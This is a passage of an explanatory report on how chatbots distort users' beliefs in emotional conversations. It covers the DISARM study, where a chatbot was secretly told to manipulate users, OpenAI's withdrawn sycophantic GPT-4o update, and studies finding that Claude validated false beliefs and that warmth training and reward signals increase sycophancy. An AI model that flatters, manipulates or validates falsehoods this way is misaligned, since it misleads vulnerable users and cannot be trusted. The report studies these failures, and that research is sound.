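Some chatbots now display "thinking" text before they answer. This text can also comfort users, though it looks like a natural way to disclose technique. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to describe a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Participants received one suggestion about each. Some first saw five seconds of text about being supportive and non-judgemental, some saw text about expertise, and the rest saw none.

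GPT-4o wrote the "thinking" text in response to a prompt that asked for a statement of the chatbot's values. A separate prompt, identical for everyone, produced the suggestion, so the "thinking" did not show how the chatbot had reached it.

People who saw the supportive text still rated the chatbot's empathy at 56 out of 100, compared with 46 among those who saw none, and also found it warmer. The text about expertise raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72. One participant said it confirmed that the chatbot's "information was based on what it considered reliable sources", although the researchers had only told the model to sound as though this were true.

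Some people called the supportive text patronising or fake, and one was disappointed because it had led them to expect more empathy than the suggestion showed. A genuine reasoning trace, in which a model works towards its answer, would be more informative. But researchers have found that even these traces can omit things that influenced the answer, so a developer shouldn't present one as a full explanation.

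### Flagging manipulative tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* provides much better evidence that disclosure can protect people, at least when the disclosure is accurate. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday subjects. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to push them towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM that exposed what the chatbot was doing.

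After the third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who opened the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it could serve.

| Measure | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
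| Shift towards the chatbot's hidden aim (belief scale of 0 to 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust in its good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Advice seemed biased (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

This is a large effect, but the researchers gave DISARM an advantage that no outside monitor would have. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic it would use, and the flags came from this plan. Two researchers who tried to identify tactics from the text alone agreed only moderately on 100 replies (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). An LLM classifier's labels barely matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). A real company's model may have no explicit plan to disclose, particularly if it learned a slant from users' ratings.

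The chatbot in the experiment was always manipulative. With no honest chatbot for comparison, it isn't clear whether people learned to recognise manipulation or just distrusted anything with a warning beside it. Someone who saw "I'm so sorry" flagged as "emotional pressure" might reject harmless sympathy. Many participants who saw the flags carried on as normal: 40% of their messages contained no pushback, and fewer than 5% directly challenged the chatbot's motives.

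Flagging manipulative replies also leaves users to defend themselves, which was Klenk's worry about treating the exposure of manipulation as a cure. If a company can tell that a reply is manipulative, it would usually do better not to send it.

### What therapists explain, and when they ask

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to tell clients, as early as is feasible, about the nature and expected course of therapy, the fees, any involvement of third parties and the limits of confidentiality. They must also give clients a chance to ask questions. If the treatment isn't yet well established, they must say so and explain the possible risks, the alternatives and that taking part is voluntary.

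These rules cover technique and goals as well as identity. A chatbot company following them would tell users that the chatbot may suggest other interpretations of events. It would also explain how it makes money, who can read the conversations and how little anyone knows about the long-term effects. All of this would appear somewhere more prominent than the terms of service.

The code doesn't require a therapist to announce every reflection or reframe. Clients agree to a general approach at the start and leave much of the detail to the therapist's judgement. This is reasonable because the therapist has training and can lose a licence. A chatbot has no licence to lose, so users have less reason to give it the same latitude.

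A practice from motivational interviewing is more useful for individual replies. A counsellor asks permission before giving information or advice, then gives it and asks what the client thinks of it. Miller and Rollnick recognise three ways to get permission. The client can ask for advice, the counsellor can ask whether the client wants some, or the counsellor can offer it with an explicit invitation to disagree, such as "This may not fit your situation."

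Under a standard manual for grading these sessions, trying to persuade a client counts against a counsellor only if the client hasn't given permission.

### Asking the graduate what they want

A chatbot could adopt the same habit with one question:

> I'm sorry, that sounds painful. Do you want me to listen, offer another way of looking at it, or help you work out what to do?

If the graduate writes "just listen", the chatbot can restate what happened and say that it makes sense they cried. It shouldn't bring up the sister's work schedule yet. But "just listen" doesn't mean "take my side", so the chatbot doesn't have to agree that the sister has never cared.

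Suppose ten minutes later the graduate asks, "Am I being unfair to her?" This is a request for a view, so asking permission again would be annoying. The chatbot could answer, "I can't tell from here. She may not have been able to get out of the shift. Does that fit what you know about her?" If the graduate had asked for advice at the start, the chatbot might have suggested asking the sister whether she tried to swap shifts.

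A user who agrees to a kind of help hasn't agreed to inaccurate claims. The graduate asked for another way of looking at it, but that doesn't permit a system to say "she wanted to be there" when it has no evidence that she did. Asking for permission can also be manipulative. "Do you want to stay angry, or are you ready to see her side?" gives the user little real choice.

### Can someone in distress consent?

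One objection to asking users for informed consent is that someone crying in a car is in no state to give it. They may pick whatever answer makes the question go away, or say yes because the chatbot has been nice to them.

How serious this is depends on what they are agreeing to. Doctors assess the capacity to consent separately for each decision, since a patient who can't weigh the risks of surgery may still be able to say whether they want a visitor. Choosing between listening and advice is much more like deciding about a visitor, because a poor choice does little harm and the graduate can change it in the next message. Agreeing to weeks of exercises that aim to change how they see their family, or to permanent storage of what they said about their sister, is a bigger decision. A company should ask for that consent when the person is calm, and make it easy to withdraw.

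Asking users in advance can also help with small choices. Someone who knows they hate getting advice when upset could save that preference as a setting while calm. They should still be able to override it, because people don't always predict well what they will want.

The other worry is that users will get tired of being asked. The early interviews for DISARM support this. The 12 participants rarely used a panel that constantly listed the chatbot's tactics, and some found it overwhelming. Most wanted to keep talking without repeated interruptions, so the researchers made one notice compulsory and everything else optional. A chatbot that offered the graduate a three-way menu after every message would provide little comfort.

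A chatbot usually needs to ask only once whether a user wants advice or just wants to talk, and the answer is often clear from the first message. For example, a user who writes "What should I text her?" wants advice. If the user ignores the question and keeps typing, listening is the safest default because it changes their view of events the least. A chatbot shouldn't wait for permission when someone may be in immediate danger, such as when a suicidal user needs to know how to reach a crisis line.

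### What the law requires

As of December 2026, most laws specifically about these chatbots focus on identity. The European Union's AI Act covers both identity and technique, but in separate articles that differ greatly in strength.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

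Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, considers how Article 5 might apply to the case of a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Under the Act's introductory text, harm can build up over time and the company need not have intended it. But Krook thinks the case would be hard to win, because the man was already in despair and someone would have to prove that the chatbot caused his death. If that case is doubtful, a sentence like "Your sister wanted to be there" falls far below Article 5's threshold.

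The same introductory text says the ban shouldn't affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as explicit consent. So the Act treats consent as relevant to technique, but only in a medical setting.

US states have passed narrower laws. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them of this every three hours and suggest a break. The law doesn't restrict techniques for keeping people engaged, although an early version would have banned giving users unpredictable rewards.

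New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the law requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, and a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It doesn't regulate other emotional techniques.

Utah's HB 452 (2025) applies to chatbots that people would reasonably take to offer therapy. They must disclose that they are AI before the first use, after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. Unusually, the law also deals with whose goals the chatbot serves. The chatbot must label adverts and reveal any sponsor, and the company can't use what someone types to choose which products to advertise to them, unless the product is the chatbot itself. If the graduate confides that they cried in the car, the company can't use that to advertise a meditation course to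 them.

Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI therapy. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and some supporting work, but it can't conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions. If a therapist uses AI with recorded or transcribed sessions, the client must know what the AI is for, agree in writing and be able to withdraw consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. But the ban applies to therapy, so it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that comforts someone about a graduation without claiming to treat them.

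Two more laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and both restrict the techniques chatbots may use, though only to protect minors. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires every companion chatbot to disclose that it is an AI at the start and every three hours. If the company knows the user is a minor, or aims the chatbot at minors, the chatbot must repeat the disclosure every hour, and the company must take reasonable measures to prevent eight "manipulative engagement techniques". These include excessive praise meant to create attachment, statements that discourage breaks, and output designed to isolate someone from family or friends.

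The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a notice only if users could reasonably think they are talking to a person. When a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must try to prevent both rewards designed to prolong use and false statements about the chatbot's identity, capabilities or training data. The rule on false statements is the closest any of these state laws comes to requiring honesty about a chatbot's abilities. Washington and Oregon also restrict guilt-inducing replies to a minor's goodbye, but neither provision covers adults.

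Oregon's law may not apply to many of these conversations. It covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional subjects and keeping up a personal dialogue. A general-purpose chatbot that comforts the graduate without asking any questions might not qualify. Washington's definition is broader, and Gluck thinks both it and California's could cover multipurpose assistants.

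China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 15, 2026. They apply to services offered to the public that provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). According to Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, the rules limit how models behave and make providers liable for breaches, so they cover more than disclosing that the service is an AI. The government's December 2025 draft would have prohibited emotional manipulation that damages the mental health of users, adults as well as children, and stopped providers from obstructing users who wanted to leave.

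| Law | In force from | Requires users to know it's an AI | Reaches technique or distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Yes, unless obvious | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | No | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | If users could be misled | No, apart from self-harm and sexual content |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | Yes | No, apart from self-harm |
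| Utah HB 452 | May 2025 | Yes, for therapy-like chatbots | Advertising only |
| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | In some uses by therapists | Bans AI therapy as a whole |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Yes | Engagement techniques, for minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | If users could be misled | Engagement techniques and some false claims, for minors |
| China's interim measures | July 2026 | Yes, under the draft | Yes, through limits on model behaviour |

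None of the US laws directly requires a chatbot to restate a user's account accurately or to avoid treating one side of a quarrel as fact. A chatbot in California could disclose that it is an AI and then tell an adult, "You understood she had to work."

### Why labels are not enough

Krook argues that lawmakers rely on labels because they assume people who know they are talking to an AI will be more careful. A label works for a fake photograph because it tells viewers that the scene never happened, but it works less well for a relationship. Users of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA knew it was a program and became emotionally involved anyway, and people who know that Replika is software still describe it as a friend. Krook compares this to a magic show, where the audience knows they are watching a trick but still falls for it.

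Krook also suggests that labels may increase trust, citing a Meta-funded study in which people trusted an application more when they knew it used AI. Krook acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, and Cheng and colleagues found the opposite. But the main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a label that lowers trust can still fail to protect anyone.

Labels are still useful because they prevent one serious deception, and people who would rather talk to a human need them. But a label does not make whatever follows it acceptable.

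Krook looks to other European laws to fill the gap. Data protection law limits what companies can do with personal information, which could make it harder to tailor manipulation to one person over months. Consumer law prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that distort a customer's decisions, and the European Commission's guidance suggests that these decisions can include spending more time on a service. Consumer law might therefore apply to a Replika chatbot that told a researcher who wanted to delete the app, "No you can't leave me." It would be much harder to apply to "you understood she had to work", which contains no sales pitch or request for the graduate to stay.

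## Why do models learn to distort, and what do developers do about it?

Models learn to distort partly because developers train them on which replies people like, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. This can happen even when developers don't intend it.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it to answer people. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps.

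1. People compare replies. A rater might see the graduate's message with reply A, "She clearly doesn't care about you," and reply B, "That sounds painful. Do you know whether she tried to get the day off?" The rater picks the better one.
2. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score.
3. The chatbot writes many replies and the preference model scores them. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

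Preference models usually turn scores into predictions like this:

`P(people choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))`

Suppose 60% of raters choose A. The preference model then learns to score A about 0.41 higher than B, because that gap corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater chooses A. This is a mild preference, since four in ten raters wanted the question.

In the third step, developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from how it wrote before. If β is the strength of that penalty, fully trained chatbots end up here:

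`new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(score gap / β)`

Say the chatbot originally wrote replies like A 20% of the time and replies like B the rest of the time.

| Penalty (β) | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of replies like A |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |

If 60% of raters prefer one reply and the rest prefer a question, a chatbot trained with a weak penalty will give the majority's choice 94% of the time. Training rewards the chatbot for giving the higher-scoring reply, not for matching the raters' split, so the people who preferred the question would hardly ever get one.

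The example assumes that the two replies differ only in whether they agree with the user. Scores from real preference models also depend on accuracy, clarity and other qualities, and a developer who rewards honesty can cancel or reverse the 0.41 gap. If B scored 0.41 higher, the chatbot would ask its question nearly every time, by the same arithmetic.

There is good evidence for the mild preference. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed a large set of human comparisons and found that people were somewhat more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, all else being equal. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which preference data also rewarded social sycophancy. That work also found that models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. A model that did this would tell both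 the graduate and the sister that they were right.

People may choose these replies because agreement makes them feel perceptive. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research in which people who had talked to agreeable models rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, and rated the models' replies as higher quality. A rater who reads the graduate's message also can't find out about the sister's shift, so they can't reward the more accurate reply and have to go by how the replies sound.

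Ratings may not be the only cause, though. Many sycophancy tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that this count conflates how strongly the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model initially held its answer, and that the later stages of training mostly change how firmly it holds its answer. Some of the habit could also come from the text that models learn from first, which contains many examples of friends taking each other's side.

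### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in which the company got the balance of rewards wrong. OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI found that it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

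OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In the numerical example, this would be like removing the reward for honesty that had been cancelling the 0.41.

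OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because a small group of users who tried the update liked it. This was a poor way to decide, because the trial mainly measured whether users liked the replies, and the new training signal had already pushed the model towards replies that users like.

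By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also admitted that it hadn't focused enough on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would also change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from flattery.

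OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but the company called its diagnosis an early assessment and didn't publish how much each change contributed. The thumbs-up signal is therefore a likely but unproven cause.

### Measuring the risk in 1.5 million conversations

The update was an accident that lasted a few days. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often an ordinary chatbot puts users at risk of being misled, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Mrinank Sharma again led the team, which included staff at Anthropic.

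They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Transcripts seldom reveal any of this directly. The researchers therefore mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion:

| Potential for | When it arises | What it might look like for the graduate |
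|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to form distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that the sister never cared |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The graduate asks whether the sister is a bad person and accepts the verdict |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | Claude writes a message cutting the sister off, and the graduate sends it unchanged |

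One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, "severe" includes confirming a delusion about a government plot or making up information. Telling the graduate that the sister never cared would more likely be "moderate", which covers validating questionable beliefs.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations a day. The other two kinds of distortion were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The 8% isn't directly comparable to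 the 0.076% because it also includes moderate cases and the other two kinds.

Claude distorted reality far more often by validating what the user already believed than by inventing things, which was rare. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. In most of these conversations the problem escalated as users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. Conversations about value judgements were more repetitive. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude replied with labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told them to leave.

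Potential for harm is a much weaker finding than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's influence over a patient, which could be abused but usually isn't. A user who regularly asks Claude for moral verdicts can be rated as having moderate potential for value judgement distortion even if the verdicts are sensible. The grades are also approximate, falling within one level of human graders' ratings more than 95% of the time. A one-level error between mild and moderate changes whether a case counts towards the 8%, which excludes mild cases.

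The researchers found signs of actual distortion in a few conversations. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because users may not return to tell the chatbot that something went badly.

The clearest cases of regret involved messages that Claude had drafted or coached. One group of about 50 cases included messages to love interests, former partners and relatives. Many of these users later said that they had instantly regretted the message, that they should have trusted their own intuition, or that it "wasn't me". Some had been rejected or blocked. A message to the sister could go wrong in the same way, even if it were better written than anything the graduate would have managed in the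 car, because the sister would be answering things that the graduate never meant.

### What users reward

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

When there were signs of actual distortion, users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their values gave much lower ones. This is probably because people usually notice when a message has ruined a friendship, but they can't recognize a belief as false while they still hold it. Ratings can therefore help developers detect advice that backfires quickly, but they are nearly useless for detecting comforting falsehoods.

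The evidence has gaps. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who want validation might also give more positive ratings in general. The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed or because different people had started leaving ratings.

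They then tested a preference model directly, using 360 invented prompts chosen to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt. The preference model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best reply from samples of different sizes. If it had favoured disempowering replies, it would have picked them more often from larger samples. For example, if one reply in five was disempowering and the model always picked such a reply when it could, its choice from eight replies would be disempowering 83% of the time.

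Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate. This preference model evidently didn't amplify the problem, as the numerical example might suggest it would, probably because it rewarded honesty as well as whatever users enjoy. But it didn't reduce the problem either, which is disappointing for a model trained to reward honesty. This was also only one company's preference model, and one trained on thumbs-up ratings alone could do worse.

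### Does training for warmth cause errors?

Developers can also make a model more agreeable by training it to sound kind. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) collected 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

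To check that this worked, they measured how much more likely each model's text was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". They then asked the original and warm models questions with verifiable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, though the abstract gives larger increases of 10 to 30 points.

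The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions:

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

With nothing added, the figure is 6.8 here instead of 7.4 because it comes from a different statistical model. Of the personal remarks, those expressing sadness widened the gap most, while those expressing anger or happiness made no clear difference. This is bad for emotional support, since sad users are the most likely to seek it.

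The warm models mostly matched the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often, so the training hadn't made them worse in general. The Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) page on the study gives an example of what changed. Most models will say that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might begin by calling it "an interesting response".

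As a control, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be cold and concise. Depending on the test, these models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Instructing the models to be warm, without extra training, also caused errors, though less consistently.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models play characters. In 9 of 13 models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed the opposite. One tiny model agreed with users 100% of the time, whatever character it played.

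*Nature* published the warmth study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The change from "makes" to "can" was wise, because an October reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), disputed the cause of the errors. Its experiments separated the effect of the warm rewriting from the effect of the conversations themselves. Much of the damage came from the conversations, which differed from the models' earlier training data.

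The cold models trained on the same conversations and did fine, but being direct and concise may have helped them answer factual questions and so hidden the damage that the conversations did. Training on replies that nobody has rewritten is therefore a fairer comparison for warm rewriting. The reply doesn't fully rule out warmth as a cause, because in its own experiments, rewarding models for empathy made them more empathetic but weakened their recall of facts and their honesty about beliefs.

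Neither set of experiments establishes how warmth affects what a model says about the sister. A warm model that agrees with a sad user's false medical claim would probably also agree with the user's account of the sister's motives, but it is much harder to judge whether that account is correct.

### What the companies' written rules say

Developers also write down how their models should behave, as in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). These documents affect training as well as public relations. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its constitution to create training examples and rank replies, so the constitution can partly replace the human raters in the first step of preference training.

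| Subject | Model Spec | Claude's Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The model should be a "firm sounding board", and its facts shouldn't change to suit the user's opinion | Claude should avoid sycophancy and "empty validation" |
| Comforting falsehoods | No white lies | No white lies |
| Manipulation | The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis | Claude must not influence people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency |
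| Emotional appeals | No general test, but the model may not escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative | Allowed if accurate and relevant |
| Reliance | The model may not undermine users' capacity or desire for human relationships | Acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection |

Both documents would rule out "Your sister wanted to be there." In a similar example from the Model Spec, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. Replying that she surely will breaks the rules, because the model would be lying to ease the user's anxiety. In another example, a user wants to drop all their friends for never understanding them. The approved reply suggests that the friends may still care, and asks whether the user has shared these feelings with them. The forbidden reply agrees that people let you down and invites the user to rely on the chatbot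 instead.

Anthropic's definition of manipulation shares the weakness of other definitions based on bypassing reason, but the constitution adds a practical test. It is a red flag if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or if it expects the person to be upset on finding out. The second criterion is better, because a model trained on users' ratings might be comfortable with soothing people. Both criteria also depend on the model knowing why it wrote something, and a model that learned from ratings to give kind interpretations might sincerely explain that it was only trying to help.

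The constitution is less clear about emphasis. It counts selective emphasis as deceptive if it creates a false impression, but it also lets Claude choose what to emphasise out of compassion. When someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude can point out that hindsight creates clarity they didn't have at the time. This is fair if the owner missed a subtle symptom, but it could create a false impression of the kind the constitution forbids if they ignored obvious symptoms for a month.

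The Model Spec has no equivalent to Anthropic's test of whether the model would be comfortable disclosing its influence. It forbids covert goals without disclosure and consent, but the business that built the product can consent instead of the person using it. In one of its examples, a company tells its customer service chatbot to use empathetic language when refusing refunds and to keep that instruction secret. The approved behaviour is to keep the secret. Few customers would be shocked to learn of the instruction, so it might well pass Anthropic's test, but the chatbot is still using an undisclosed emotional technique that serves the company.

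A business can also explicitly override the Model Spec's rules on honesty and flattery, which are only defaults. It can't override the rule on human relationships, and OpenAI separately says it won't allow its models to be used for manipulation. Anthropic lets businesses give Claude a different name and personality, but they can't tell it to use deceptive tactics that could harm users or to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

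Models don't always follow their developers' written rules. The Model Spec says that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow it, and *SpecEval* (2025) gives the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example, since the rules already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released it. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, mentions a smaller failure, in which ChatGPT is supposed to be warm without seeking emotional bonds but apologises more often than OpenAI intended.

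### Can developers reduce agreement without losing warmth?

In principle, a model can be warm without taking the user's side, because Chi and colleagues found that warm replies were hardly more likely than cool ones to do so. In practice, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* found some trade-off. Training models to adapt their tone to the task improved honesty and reduced sycophancy more, while training them to be warm increased empathy more consistently. Simply instructing a model to behave differently didn't reliably remove sycophancy.

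Changing the form of the user's message may reduce sycophancy more than instructing the model does. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites research in which models were more sycophantic towards statements than questions, and more so when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person. "She has never cared about me" has all three features. Rephrasing such messages as questions reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

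A chatbot could do this privately by considering "Does this person's sister care about them?" before it replies. But the graduate didn't ask that question, and a reply that only answered it would ignore the crying. The chatbot would need to use the question to decide what it can claim about the sister, and the original message to decide how to respond.

The opposite danger is a model that contradicts people needlessly. Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't detect this because they added only false beliefs to their questions, and Cheng and colleagues couldn't detect it with their forum posts either. Companies' sycophancy results in system cards, the reports that accompany major new models, can have the same gap.

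Training a model never to give way to users could also stop it from correcting its own mistakes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a test that used mathematical and medical questions and counted 58.2% of cases as sycophantic. Models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases. In the other 43.5%, they switched from an incorrect answer to a correct one, so this training would have prevented about three good corrections for every harmful change.

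If the chatbot writes, "She may not have been able to get out of the shift," it should drop the suggestion when the graduate replies, "She posted photos from the beach that afternoon," but not just because the graduate insists that she doesn't care.
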